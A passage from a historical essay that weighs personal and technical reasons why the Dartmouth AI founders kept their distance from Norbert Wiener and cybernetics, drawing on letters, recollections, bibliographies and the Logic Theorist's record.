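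Wiener's papers at MIT may show whether he was invited. They include a folder for May to August 1956, which holds a letter of 2 June from the mathematician P. Masani (*P. Masani of The Institute of Science to Wiener*, 1956). An invitation might be in that folder or in those for the preceding months, since the organisers were already recruiting in February and March. A letter from Wiener declining to come would greatly weaken the idea that the organisers avoided him. If the folders held nothing from the organisers, it would be more likely that they never invited him.

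The organisers may also have passed over Wiener because he had broken with McCulloch's group in 1951. Anyone who hoped to have McCulloch or Selfridge at Dartmouth might have expected trouble from inviting Wiener as well. That reason would be personal, but it would have more to do with Wiener's quarrel than with McCarthy's wish not to have a guru. This is only a guess, since none of the organisers' known letters mentions the quarrel.

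### Where Wiener was in 1955 and 1956

Wiener was abroad for much of the time the organisers were recruiting. SNAC lists him as a visiting professor at the Indian Statistical Institute in Calcutta in 1955–56, then on a lecture tour of Japan, and then teaching a summer course at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1956. It does not give the date in 1955 when he left for India, but a photograph dated 27 February 1956 shows him and his wife there with the institute's founder (MIT Libraries' *Norbert Wiener and Mrs. Wiener with Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis in India, 1956*).

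The Japanese tour is better documented, because Wiener's former student Shikao Ikehara saved letters and newspaper cuttings about it. Technology and Society's *Ikehara Collection* (2017) reproduces Ikehara's articles announcing the visit. They date the tour from 6 April to the end of May and list lectures in eight cities, the first in Tokyo on 17 April and the last in Kyoto on 28 May. Wiener was therefore in Japan when McCarthy sent his list of eleven to Morison on 26 May.

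The workshop began about three weeks after the Kyoto lecture. Wiener's biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, quoted in Technology and Society, say that he taught a summer course on cybernetics at UCLA on his way home. The course probably fell between mid-June and mid-August, in which case it would have overlapped with the workshop. Wiener would have had to cross the country to get from Los Angeles to Hanover.

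These commitments are enough to explain why Wiener did not spend the summer at Dartmouth. They don't explain as well why he didn't make a short visit, since the workshop was long and many participants came for only a day or so. He may have had time before or after the course. He may also have been tired of travelling, at 61 and after months in Asia, or may not have wanted to go.

Wiener's travels also cannot explain why the organisers seem not to have considered him. When McCarthy and Shannon discussed names with Morison in June 1955, they were planning for the following summer and could suggest people without knowing whether they would be free. They suggested Ashby and MacKay, who both worked in England. The organisers could have posted an invitation to Wiener in Calcutta, and he could have declined it. McCarthy also could have put him on a mailing list in September without knowing where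 he was spending the summer.

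## What Minsky, Newell and Simon said about Wiener

In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy reported Minsky's view of Wiener but not Newell's or Simon's, and he did not claim that the other founders shared his wish to avoid Wiener. The three had different dealings with Wiener. Minsky worked in Wiener's department at MIT, Wiener had scorned Simon for borrowing from cybernetics, and Newell came to artificial intelligence partly through one of Wiener's former students.

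### Minsky's recollections

According to McCarthy, Minsky said that neither Wiener nor von Neumann had influenced him, because he didn't agree with their ideas. Minsky named McCulloch, Pitts and Nicolas Rashevsky, a pioneer of mathematical biology, as influences. McCarthy's phrase "with whom he had personal contact" could refer to both Wiener and von Neumann or only to von Neumann, who sat on Minsky's thesis committee.

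According to McCarthy, Minsky's reason was purely intellectual. Minsky gave the same reason for von Neumann, who had helped him early in his career, so "I didn't agree with his ideas" is less likely to have been a polite way of saying that he disliked Wiener. But McCarthy doesn't report which ideas Minsky meant, and he is summarizing what Minsky told him more than thirty years after Dartmouth.

Minsky had written warmly about Wiener himself five years earlier. In *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition*, which accompanied the 1983 microfiche release of the MIT laboratory's early memos, he recalled that he and McCarthy started the laboratory shortly after becoming assistant professors of mathematics. He thanked several people whose help he thought nobody had fairly documented, including four "brave mathematicians" who "supported our intolerable conceits": Norman Levinson, Witold Hurewicz,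 Shannon and Wiener.

Minsky didn't say what Wiener did. A senior professor could have backed the two appointments, spoken up for the laboratory, or just tolerated it. Minsky also warned that his memory was treacherous and that he had written hastily, and he did date McCarthy's departure for Stanford to around 1964, two years late. Hurewicz died in September 1956, well before the laboratory existed, so he can only have encouraged Minsky or McCarthy earlier. The list is therefore poor evidence that Wiener helped to found the laboratory, but it is better evidence of how Minsky felt about him in 1983, since nobody had asked Minsky to thank him.

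In the same essay, Minsky credited other people for ideas. As a Harvard undergraduate he had been fascinated by McCulloch, Pitts, Selfridge and the neurophysiologist Jerome Lettvin, "in the great days of early cybernetics". He joined Selfridge's group at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1956, and thought he had perhaps learned from Selfridge, and through him from McCulloch, how to run a laboratory. Both in this essay and in what he told McCarthy in 1988, cybernetics inspired him through people other than Wiener.

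Minsky's affection for McCulloch lasted. In a filmed interview from January 2011, Web of Stories' *Warren McCulloch*, Minsky described spending most of a year "just hanging around him" around the time the AI laboratory began. He joined McCulloch on trips and watched him address six or seven psychologists as though he were speaking to the whole world. McCulloch had a grand view of the importance of cybernetics, which Minsky said was correct. Minsky thought people might one day rank McCulloch with Bertrand Russell among the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century.

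Minsky mentioned Wiener in this interview only to say that McCulloch came first. He said that McCulloch and Pitts published their paper in 1943, many years before Wiener "came on the scene". That is unfair to Wiener, whose joint paper on feedback came out the same year. Minsky was 83 and talking without notes, and he may have been thinking of the date of *Cybernetics*, which he gave as 1949 instead of 1948. Still, the slip shows that he sided with McCulloch on who deserved credit for cybernetics.

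None of Minsky's remarks about Wiener discussed here expresses personal dislike, though he might have had reason to take sides. The four people who fascinated him as a student were the group that Wiener broke with in 1951, and a young admirer of McCulloch could easily have resented Wiener for it. Minsky doesn't mention the quarrel in either recollection, and in 1983 he praised McCulloch and thanked Wiener in consecutive sentences.

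### The Harvard fellowship

Wiener may also have helped Minsky before the Dartmouth workshop. When Minsky finished his doctorate, von Neumann, Wiener and Shannon supported his admission to Harvard's Junior Fellows, according to *Marvin Minsky*, a short biography by the computer scientist Patrick Winston. Winston wrote it for the Turing Award, which Minsky won in 1969.

The fellowship gave Minsky three years, from 1954 to 1957, to work on whatever he liked. He later compared the fellows to a Rotary Club, because nearly every one was in a different field. They included the poets Donald Hall and John Hollander, the biologist E. O. Wilson and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

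Winston was well placed to know the story, but he probably heard it from Minsky, whom he worked under at MIT and succeeded as director of the laboratory. He gives no source, doesn't say whether Wiener wrote a letter, and is imprecise about other dates (he puts the founding of the laboratory in the early 1960s). The claim is plausible, since an applicant with a thesis on nerve nets would naturally have turned to these three men. Confirming it would take a document from 1954, which might be in Harvard's files on the fellowship or in Wiener's correspondence.

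If the story is true, Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth organisers, owed Wiener a favour and would have known that Wiener was willing to help a beginner whose ideas differed from his own. Fear of Wiener would then be an unlikely motive for Minsky. The story has no bearing on McCarthy's motives, since Wiener had done him no such favour.

### Wiener in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*

Minsky's publications from the time are a useful check on his later statements. By his own account, the laboratory's early strategy was to be "unscholarly". He and his colleagues assumed their work was new and saw little need to review the literature, so it would mean very little if they didn't cite Wiener in their memos. But in 1960 the Institute of Radio Engineers asked Minsky for a survey of the whole field, and in it he cited other people's work extensively.

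Many later researchers treated Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) as the field's programme. The paper lists 95 numbered works. The table counts those written or co-written by the people Minsky later said had or had not influenced him, and by three others close to cybernetics.

| | Works listed | Minsky's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Selfridge | 5 | Considered his method for finding useful features of patterns of the greatest importance, though incomplete |
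| McCulloch | 3 | Called his 1947 paper with Pitts "pioneering" and broadly agreed with him about free will |
| Pitts | 2 | Both written with McCulloch |
| Ashby | 2 | Praised his discussion of search but doubted his idea of "ultrastability" |
| MacKay | 2 | Was unconvinced by his praise of analog devices |
| Rashevsky | 1 | Praised his "bold pioneering" |
| Wiener | 1 | Referred readers to *Cybernetics* on feedback and on recognising patterns |
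| Von Neumann | 0 | None |

The counts agree well with what Minsky told McCarthy in 1988. In 1960 he was already praising Rashevsky, McCulloch and Pitts, and he made little use of Wiener and less of von Neumann. So he didn't invent this account of his influences after cybernetics went out of fashion. The single listing for Wiener doesn't show that Minsky was personally avoiding him, since von Neumann has no listings and there is no reason to think Minsky was avoiding von Neumann.

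Both references to *Cybernetics* concern technical points. The first is about what Minsky called hill-climbing, in which a machine improves its performance by small adjustments. Suppose a machine has several dials, each wobbling slightly at random, and one meter that shows how well the machine is doing. A small change in the meter reading is then roughly *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + …, where *d* is how far a dial moved and *s* is how much the reading rises per unit of movement. A unit attached to the first dial multiplies each change in the reading by its own *d*₁ and averages the results. If the wobbles are independent and average zero, the other dials' contributions cancel, leaving *s*₁ times the average of *d*₁².

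With two dials, *s*₁ = 3 and *s*₂ = −1, and wobbles of 0.1 in either direction, the averages are 0.03 and −0.01. The first unit should therefore turn its dial up and the second should turn its dial down, although both receive the same meter reading. Minsky told readers to compare this with Wiener's discussion of "informative feedback". Wiener's example was a driver on an icy road who repeatedly moves the steering wheel a little to feel whether the car is about to skid. In both cases the controller disturbs the system slightly to learn about it.

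The other reference concerns how a machine could recognise a shape at any size, or a chord at any pitch. Pitts and McCulloch had proposed measuring every transformed version of the input and averaging the measurements. The average is the same whichever version the machine receives, because every version produces the same full set. Minsky explained the method, noted that Wiener had discussed it too, and judged that it would probably have few practical uses.

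Minsky cited Wiener as he would any other professional source, on points where Wiener's work was relevant. He also wrote that he had discussed the subjects of the paper with almost every author he cited. Wiener may have been an exception, but the two men were in the same department.

Minsky's bibliography leaves out Wiener's article of May 1960 in *Science*, though it includes Arthur Samuel's reply, a letter published in the same journal on 16 September. Minsky disputed part of Samuel's argument in a footnote. The Institute received his paper on 24 October, little more than five weeks after the letter appeared, so he was following the exchange closely and almost certainly knew what Samuel was answering. He had an innocent reason for leaving the article out, since his footnote was about whether machines can think and Wiener was writing about the consequences of automation. Minsky also said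 that the paper left out much relevant work and that he would soon publish a fuller bibliography.

Mitchell titled her commentary on Minsky's survey *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, setting the two approaches against each other. Minsky did put symbolic programs at the centre of the field, but he was still reading cyberneticians and arguing with them on particular points, much as McCarthy had argued with Ashby at Dartmouth about the homeostat.

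### Minsky's history of cybernetics

Minsky later treated artificial intelligence as one of the lines of work into which cybernetics had divided. He gave this account in his introduction to *Semantic Information Processing* (1968), a collection of work mainly by his students. A book review of *Semantic Information Processing* (1970) in the *Review of Metaphysics* lists three avenues that research had followed since the early 1950s:

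- looking for self-organising systems, which arrange their own connections as Ashby's homeostat did;
- building working models of human behaviour that incorporate particular psychological theories;
- building "heuristic" machines, which solve problems by whatever shortcuts work, whether or not people think that way.

Newell and Simon belong mainly to the second avenue, and Minsky and McCarthy to the third. Historians have found the division useful. Roberto Cordeschi's *Steps toward the synthetic method* compares MacKay's self-organising systems with the psychology of Newell and Simon, which he treats as the human-oriented side of early artificial intelligence.

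This account is hard to reconcile with a wish to hide where the field came from. McCarthy said he had wanted to escape association with cybernetics, but Minsky was willing to name it as the origin of his own work. He did so again in Edge's *Smart Machines*, his chapter of John Brockman's *The Third Culture* (1995), where he wrote that technical research toward machine intelligence really started with "what was first called cybernetics".

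But Minsky could honour cybernetics without honouring Wiener. He saw McCulloch as its central figure, and none of the three avenues is defined by feedback, the idea most closely tied to Wiener. Someone who learned the history from Minsky would know that artificial intelligence grew out of cybernetics, but might well not learn why Wiener worried about it.

### Simon

Simon was the only one of the four founders who had tried cybernetics in something like Wiener's sense. In 1952 he published an article in *Econometrica* that applied servomechanism theory to factory production. A servomechanism is a device that uses feedback to hold a moving part where an operator wants it. Simon treated warehouse stock the same way. The factory compares its stock with a target and changes its rate of production according to the gap, and the analyst asks whether the stock will settle or keep swinging above and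 below the target.

Two years later Wiener dismissed economic work by Simon and Holt in the blunt letter mentioned earlier. The letter gave Simon the most obvious reason of the three men for a grudge, but it is a poor explanation for why he took up computer programs. The dates do fit, since McCarthy thought that Newell and Simon began continuous work on artificial intelligence in 1954. But Simon took up programs alongside the research that Wiener had criticised, and in 1960 he, Holt and two other economists published a book on planning production and inventories.

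Simon sometimes traced artificial intelligence to operations research, the use of mathematics to advise armies and companies on decisions, rather than to cybernetics. In 1987 he wrote that the history of artificial intelligence went back almost to the beginnings of operations research. The economic historian Philip Mirowski quotes the passage in his essay on Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979), a popular history based on interviews with the founders (Mirowski (2003), *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*). Simon was writing in a journal for operations researchers and urging them to work with artificial intelligence researchers, so he had reason to stress what the fields shared. The passage does not show that he thought cybernetics had contributed nothing.

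McCorduck treated cybernetics as one of several sources of the new science. Mirowski thinks she also treated it as the failure that pointed the way forward. In his view, Simon's opinions dominate her book "in ways both big and small" because of her friendships at Carnegie Mellon University, where Simon and Newell taught. Her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), supports his claim about the friendships. In it, she wrote that she had known all four founders for decades and called them "American geniuses".

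If Mirowski is right, Simon probably thought that cybernetics had failed as a way of building intelligent machines. But this inference relies on two other writers, and it concerns a research programme, so it isn't evidence that Simon disliked Wiener. Nothing quoted from Simon here is hostile to Wiener personally.

### Newell

There is less evidence about Newell, but it connects him with Wiener's circle on friendly terms. In the autumn of 1954 Selfridge visited RAND and described a computer program that learned to recognise letters and other patterns. Newell later remembered the talk as the moment he saw what computers could do, and he soon began designing a program to play chess. His paper on it appeared in the proceedings of a computer conference in March 1955, alongside papers on pattern recognition by Selfridge and his colleague Gerald Dinneen.

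Selfridge had studied under Wiener at MIT, so Newell got his start partly from someone Wiener had trained. But the influence came from a program running on a digital computer, and by 1954 Selfridge was on the other side of the quarrel from Wiener. Newell could have learned everything he needed from the talk without forming any opinion of Wiener.

McCarthy thought highly of the result. In *The Dartmouth Conference* he wrote that Newell deserved to be called the first professional in computer-based artificial intelligence, because others who had written about the subject were not working on it full time. But he doesn't report asking Newell about Wiener. The statements about Newell collected here show no sign that he personally disliked Wiener, but they are too few to rule it out.

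### The name "complex information processing"

Newell and Simon had their own name for their work, "complex information processing", and kept using it after the Dartmouth workshop launched McCarthy's "artificial intelligence". Their first paper on the Logic Theorist, "The Logic Theory Machine: A Complex Information Processing System", came out in September 1956, the month after the workshop ended.

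McCarthy said Newell and Simon were already established by then and kept using their own term for some years. Part of the reason is that a group with a working program and two years of results did not need a new name to attract attention, though a junior mathematician planning a summer meeting might.

Simon also objected to the word "artificial". In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) he complained that it sounded pejorative, since people use it to mean fake or affected. He wrote that his group had preferred "complex information processing" and "simulation of cognitive processes", but "simulation" had the same problem, because a dictionary would also define it as pretence. He accepted that "artificial intelligence" would stay in use and thought it would be easier to clean up the phrase than to get rid of it. He believed that somebody at MIT had coined it, so he probably did not associate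 it with McCarthy's reasons for choosing it at Dartmouth.

"Information processing" also suited Newell and Simon's research. They wanted to explain how people solve problems, and the phrase applies equally to a person and a computer. McCarthy recalled that they were the only participants at Dartmouth who studied human behaviour. He wanted to use computers to solve certain kinds of problems, and looked to human behaviour only for clues.

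Mirowski also offers an explanation based on operations research. In the early 1950s, operations researchers were good at well-specified problems, such as finding the cheapest way to ship known quantities of goods between known places. Generals and company presidents more often face unspecified problems, where they have to decide what the options are and what would count as success. According to Mirowski, Newell and Simon argued that researchers would reach the top levels of an organisation only if they learned to handle such problems, and they called the discipline that would do this "complex information processing". J. C. Shaw, who wrote the Logic Theorist with them, told McCorduck in 1975 that he had seen artificial intelligence as a way past the limits of operations research.

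On this account, Newell and Simon were trying to get beyond the established field of operations research, and cybernetics had little to do with it. That is convincing for two men who worked at RAND and in a business school. Mirowski goes further and argues, with less support, that the same situation made the name "artificial intelligence" attractive. McCarthy did borrow the idea of a summer study from RAND, which he had heard had run a successful one on a defence topic. But when he explained the name, he talked about *Automata Studies* and cybernetics, not operations research.

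In 1956 at least two groups were working on intelligent programs, and neither called its work cybernetics. McCarthy says he was avoiding both the word and Wiener. Newell and Simon had sufficient reasons, unrelated to Wiener, for using their own term, and they were no more eager to adopt McCarthy's term than Wiener's. The absence of the word "cybernetics" from a founder's papers is therefore weak evidence that he was avoiding Wiener.

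The two names also reflected a real difference among the founders, though perhaps a smaller one than the founders claimed. Minsky told McCorduck in October 1974 that Newell and Simon had always "pretended" to be interested in how humans work, while he and his colleagues had pretended not to care very much.

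## The technical disagreement between cybernetics and symbolic AI

If the founders had good scientific reasons to move away from cybernetics, their distance from Wiener may need no personal explanation. McCarthy gave one such reason when he called the concentration on analog feedback misguided. But a technical disagreement can explain why he chose the name "artificial intelligence" only if the disagreement already existed in the summer of 1955, and many accounts of the split describe the field as it was much later.

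### Correcting an error and searching for a proof

A feedback device has to measure how far it is from its goal. Suppose an automatic helmsman measures that a ship is pointing 10 degrees off course, and each correction turns the ship by *k* times the measured error. The new error is (1 − *k*) times the old one, so the error shrinks toward zero for any *k* between 0 and 2. With *k* = 0.5, the errors run 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25. With *k* = 1.5, the ship swings past its course every time but still settles, with errors of 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25. With *k* = 2.5, the swings grow, and the errors run 10, −15, 22.5.

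A half-finished proof has no compass reading. Newell, Simon and Shaw's Logic Theorist worked backwards from the statement it had to prove, using rules of thumb, or heuristics, that often helped but might fail. The original 1956 version had three methods, as Moews and Shrager (2026) explain in *Executable Archaeology*:

- substitution, which looks for an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the wanted statement when other expressions replace its letters;
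- detachment, which looks for a theorem "if A then B" where B is the wanted statement, and then tries to prove A;
- chaining, which gets "if A then C" from "if A then B" and "if B then C".

Take the statement *p* → *p*, meaning "if *p* then *p*". It is theorem 2.08 in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. Here is a simplified search for a proof:

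1. Substitution fails, because no axiom or earlier theorem has the right form.
2. Detachment finds the earlier theorem *q* → (*p* → *q*). Replacing *q* with *p* gives *p* → (*p* → *p*), which ends in the wanted statement. The program would now have to prove *p* by itself, which is impossible, since *p* could be any statement, true or false.
3. Chaining finds the earlier theorem *p* → (*p* or *p*), which begins in the right place. That leaves (*p* or *p*) → *p* to prove, and this is an axiom, so the proof is complete.

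The second and third steps each left one short statement to prove. No error like the helmsman's 10 degrees showed that one was a dead end and the other was nearly finished. The best technical argument for the founders' approach is that on many problems people solve by reasoning, a machine has no obvious error to reduce, so it needs some other way to choose its next step.

But the contrast is less sharp than it looks. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon described the program as "obtaining a feedback of the results" of a choice to guide the next step, in a passage that Cordeschi quotes in *AI Turns Fifty* (2007). They evidently thought a program could use feedback without being an analog device.

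### What the Logic Theorist proved

The Logic Theorist is best known for proving 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia*. The version that did this ran on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer, which printed its first proof in August 1956. Newell and Simon had tested the original version by hand, with Simon's wife, children and graduate students acting as parts of the machine.

Moews and Shrager recently got the original version to run on a computer, probably for the first time. Moews also ran a teaching version from 1963. As in the 1957 experiments, the programs could use every earlier theorem in the chapter, including any they had failed to prove.

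| Version | Where it ran | Theorems proved, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1956 | A modern computer, 2026 | 40 |
| Second version, 1957 | JOHNNIAC | 38 |
| Teaching version, 1963 | A simulated IBM 7094, 2026 | 33, plus 2 doubtful |

Moews had to correct the original program before it would work. One routine, for example, could loop forever by replacing a letter with an expression containing that same letter. The 40 proofs came from the corrected program, but they show that the design was sound. In May 1956 Newell and Simon had reported that their hand simulations suggested the program would prove the theorems in the chapter, which was somewhat optimistic.

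One of the two doubtful proofs, that of theorem 2.13 ("*p* or not-not-not-*p*"), shows the limits of the method. Newell, Shaw and Simon had explained that the program could not prove this theorem. The 1963 version printed a proof only because its author had given it an invalid chaining rule that happened to work in this case.

By the end of 1956 Newell and Simon had a good scientific reason, unrelated to Wiener, to prefer symbolic programs. But the Logic Theorist came too late to explain why McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in August 1955. Newell, Simon and Shaw decided to try geometry problems only in October, and soon switched to logic to avoid having to simulate diagrams.

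### Whether the cyberneticians thought in terms of programs

McCarthy drew a second technical contrast in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the key to AI was programming computers rather than building machines, and that this idea was first emphasized publicly at Dartmouth. He said that Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch, Ashby and MacKay had not thought in those terms, which surprised him in von Neumann's case. He acknowledged that Alan Turing had made the point in 1950, but when he asked a historical panel in about 1979 who had read Turing's paper early in their AI work, nobody had.

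McCarthy was wrong about the first public emphasis. Shannon's 1950 article on chess, which Cordeschi discusses at length, explained that a digital computer could do more than arithmetic because its symbols could stand for chess positions or words and it could proceed by trial and error. The crucial instruction was the conditional branch, in which the computer compares two numbers in memory and takes its next instruction from one of two places, depending on which number is larger.

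Anthony Oettinger, then at Cambridge in England, used such instructions in a learning program published in 1952. The program simulated a child sent out shopping. It searched simulated shops at random until it found the requested item, then stored the location so that it could go straight to the right shop the next time. It also recorded other goods it came across during the search, in case they were needed later.

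Cordeschi argues that a conditional branch lets a digital computer imitate a feedback-controlled device, because in both cases the result of one action determines the next. Oettinger didn't necessarily get the idea from Wiener, since the papers on machine intelligence that influenced him were by Shannon, Turing and the computer designer Maurice Wilkes. But the similarity means that a person could move from feedback devices to programs without abandoning the central idea of cybernetics.

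Some cyberneticians knew about this work before Dartmouth. In March 1955 McCulloch sat on a panel with Oettinger and Rochester at an engineering convention to discuss machines that would simulate the brain. Rochester described simulations he had programmed on an IBM computer, and Pitts and Minsky were among the invited discussants. McCarthy's claim is therefore defensible only in a weaker form, that the cyberneticians knew others were writing programs but did not make programming the centre of their own research.

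In that form it is fair to Ashby, who built the homeostat, but only partly fair to Wiener, whose 1948 chapter on computing machines comes close to describing a program. He wrote that a machine should receive its data and the rules for combining them at the start, with instructions for every situation that might arise, and so would have to be a logical machine as well as an arithmetical one. But he was mainly interested in comparing such a machine with the nervous system. He did not set out to write programs that reasoned, as Newell and Simon later did.

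### Was "analog feedback" a fair description?

Wiener's inventions were often analog. In the preface he added to *Cybernetics* in 1961, he described a way to imitate an unknown circuit with a set of known ones. An engineer feeds the same random electrical noise into all the circuits, multiplies each known circuit's output by the unknown circuit's output, and averages each product over time. The averages show how much of each known circuit to include in the imitation. With suitable feedback, the known circuits can adjust themselves. The method depends on continuously varying currents, and Wiener complained that a good electrical multiplier was hard to build.

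But McCarthy's charge does not fit everything Wiener wrote about machines. In the 1948 chapter, Wiener treated nerve cells as relays that are either on or off, which is a digital picture of the brain. The charge fits McCulloch and Pitts even less, because their model of the nervous system was digital from the beginning. McCarthy was describing one part of cybernetics, though it was the part most closely associated with Wiener.

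In the 1961 preface, Wiener also explained how Samuel's checkers program learned. The program gave each feature of a position, such as the number of pieces or their mobility, a weight, and chose the move with the highest total. Wiener said that with fixed weights the program would be rigid and would not learn, but it occasionally recalculated them to better predict which games it would win. He reported that colleagues at MIT had found rigid programs so hard to write that they urgently needed devices "to program this programming".

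Samuel reported that the program started with only the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features. The list did not specify how much each feature mattered or even whether it was good or bad. Like the helmsman, the program used its results to correct itself. McCarthy named Samuel among those who had already written programs by the time of Dartmouth, so one of McCarthy's own examples of the new approach was a feedback system running on a digital computer.

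Wiener's preface shows that he had no principled objection to programs. It doesn't show what he thought in 1955, because he wrote it after Samuel published his results and may have taken more interest in programs by then. If McCarthy had called his subject cybernetics and written programs, he might have had to argue with Wiener about emphasis, but probably not about whether programs belonged in the subject.

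### Networks and symbols in 1956

The split between symbolic methods and brain models was also incomplete when the founders met at Dartmouth. The proposal for the meeting included neuron nets, and both Minsky and Rochester had worked on them.

Rochester's simulations tested the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that when nerve cells are repeatedly active together, the connections between them strengthen until the cells form a group, which he called a cell assembly. Rochester programmed an IBM 701 to see whether such groups would form, and they did not. One of Hebb's students then revised the theory, and Rochester tried again with 63 simulated cells, each connected to about eight others, and got better results (as Cordeschi recounts).

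Rochester was thus programming a digital computer to study nerve nets. This would put him with the founders of AI under McCarthy's contrast between programming computers and building machines, but with the cyberneticians under the contrast between symbols and brain models. Someone could easily take different sides in these two disagreements, though people often treat them as one.

The first publications after the workshop were evenly divided between the two approaches. McCarthy had hoped to present several of the workshop's results at a symposium on information theory in September 1956, but he missed a deadline. According to Solomonoff, only two papers connected with the workshop appeared in the proceedings. One was Newell and Simon's on the Logic Theorist, and the other was by Rochester and his colleagues on cell assemblies.

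As early as 1955, Pitts told a computer conference that researchers like Selfridge were imitating the nervous system, while Newell preferred to imitate "the hierarchy of final causes traditionally called the mind". He expected both approaches to eventually lead to the same result. Pitts was as much a cybernetician as anyone, and he did not seem to consider the difference a reason for separate fields.

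### Minsky's change of approach

Minsky moved from nerve nets to symbols during the 1950s, and late in life he credited Ray Solomonoff with the change. At Dartmouth, Solomonoff circulated a paper on a machine that would learn to predict patterns of symbols. The machine would track how useful each way of combining symbols had been for prediction, and use the best ones to make new combinations. In a tribute after Solomonoff's death, Minsky wrote that these ideas "completely replaced my older approach". Solomonoff's widow, Grace, quotes the tribute in her history of the workshop. In 2011 Minsky told her again that the paper had led him to switch from neural nets.

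A memorial tribute is likely to be generous, and Minsky had had doubts for some time. In 1951 he and a former classmate built a machine that learned to find its way through a maze. It had about forty artificial nerve cells, made from vacuum tubes and connected at random. Minsky later recalled that the experience helped convince him how hard it would be to get intelligence from machines of this kind. At the convention in March 1955, he told McCulloch that he was sceptical of models that spread a memory across a whole network.

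So Minsky had a technical disagreement with some cyberneticians before McCarthy named the field, which is evidence for the intellectual explanation, at least in his case. But he was disagreeing with McCulloch, whom he continued to admire, and his doubts were about self-organising networks rather than the kind of feedback that McCarthy associated with Wiener.

Solomonoff probably gave Minsky an alternative when Minsky was already dissatisfied. At Dartmouth, Minsky also sketched a program to prove theorems in geometry. He later said that he had simulated its search procedure by hand in about an hour, and that this was why the Logic Theorist had not impressed him more.

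In 1958, Minsky publicly defended his change of approach at a symposium in Teddington, England. He contrasted programs that manipulate symbolic expressions with "network" machines that have fairly simple powers of self-organisation, and he thought the network machines unpromising for really sophisticated behaviour. Even if scientists discovered how the brain produces intelligence, he expected much of the remaining theory to resemble the symbolic kind. He therefore thought most of the effort should go into heuristic programming, which he said some people called artificial intelligence.

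The Teddington paper supports the intellectual explanation because Minsky made a technical argument in it before anyone could know which approach would do better, and the argument doesn't depend on his opinion of any person. But he made it three years after the proposal, and it doesn't show what McCarthy's reasons were.

### How the two approaches became rivals

Newell's *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983) describes the history of AI as a series of choices between two alternatives. One choice was between symbolic systems and what he called continuous systems, a term that recalls analog control. According to a summary of the essay in *Communications of the ACM*, Newell and the other founders defined AI around symbols, and AI researchers went into university computer science departments while people who studied continuous systems went into electrical engineering.

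Researchers in different departments teach different students and apply for different funding, so they can lose touch even if they get on well. This could explain some of the distance between AI and cybernetics, but not McCarthy's in 1955, because most computer science departments appeared in the 1960s.

Newell's scheme also makes the early field look tidier than it was. McCulloch and Pitts modeled nerve cells as either on or off, not as continuous, Rochester's nets ran on a digital computer, and Samuel's program adjusted numerical weights. Newell had been on the winning side of the choice he described, though he said at the start of the essay that real histories of AI were still to come.

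Cordeschi gives more weight to what people were trying to do with computers in the years just before Dartmouth. He traces heuristic programming partly to Simon's view that real managers know only some of the facts and usually look for a solution that is good enough, because finding the best one would take too long. Simon thought programs could work the same way on problems where the standard mathematical methods failed.

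According to Cordeschi, success with such programs was one of the main reasons symbolic AI prevailed over neural nets. Another was that its supporters came to see it as a science of the mind that did not have to wait for a science of the brain. In 1961, however, Simon wrote that people who simulated nerve nets shared his group's goal of explaining behaviour and were working closer to physiology. Newell and Simon's technical choice, at least, can be explained convincingly with little reference to Wiener.

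The change also took longer than the usual story about Dartmouth implies. Communications of the ACM reports that Cardon and colleagues (2018), who studied citation patterns, found neural-network research more prominent than symbolic research through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, but cited much less often in the 1970s and 1980s. Citations measure attention, which depends on money and fashion as well as argument, and neural networks were only one part of cybernetics. Still, *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (2025) quotes, in its historical passage, a claim that the birth of AI at Dartmouth "effectively liquidated" research on neural networks and adaptive machines. That claim is hard to reconcile with the citation data, which show that this research continued for years after the workshop.

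### Modern views of the split

Neural networks have since replaced symbolic programs as the main approach to AI, and some researchers now think Wiener was closer to the right path. *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence* (2022) describes its theory of learning as a return to AI's roots in cybernetics. It lists ideas it shares with Wiener's book, including feedback, learning through games and the compact coding of information. It leaves open whether symbolic reasoning can emerge from this kind of learning or programmers have to build it in.

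Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* that the recent progress of AI fits Wiener's programme of the 1940s better than the Dartmouth proposal, and that "Renaissance of Cybernetics" would be a better name for it. As they see it, Wiener wanted to reproduce the intelligence that animals have, such as learning to predict the world and correcting errors, while the Dartmouth group wanted to reproduce abstraction, language and logical deduction, which distinguish humans from animals. They think today's systems mostly reproduce the kind of intelligence Wiener wanted.

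Researchers have reached many of the Dartmouth proposal's goals by methods closer to Wiener's. The proposal called for machines that could use language and solve problems that only humans could then solve, and today's systems do both. These systems are neural networks, which learn by measuring the error in their output and adjusting their connections to reduce it. This is much more like a helmsman correcting a ship's course than like the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems by manipulating symbols.

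Machine learning's methods resemble those of cybernetics only to a degree. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* criticizes most machine learning theory as still static and says that ideas about stability and feedback have only recently begun to return. Static theory treats the data as fixed, while Wiener was interested in systems whose actions change what they observe next.

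Buchanan and colleagues also describe the Dartmouth organisers as ambitious young scientists who wanted to break away from cybernetics and establish their own legacy. They may be right, but the passage they quote from the proposal contains only technical aims. They exaggerate Wiener's influence too. For instance, they say his cybernetics programme inspired McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper, but Pitts did not join Wiener at MIT until that autumn.

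McCarthy could have sincerely believed in 1955 that analog feedback was a dead end and been wrong, so the success of neural networks does not show that his objection was an excuse to avoid Wiener. The success of symbolic programs would not have shown that he was sincere either, since he could have had a good argument against Wiener's theory and still been glad of a reason to avoid him.

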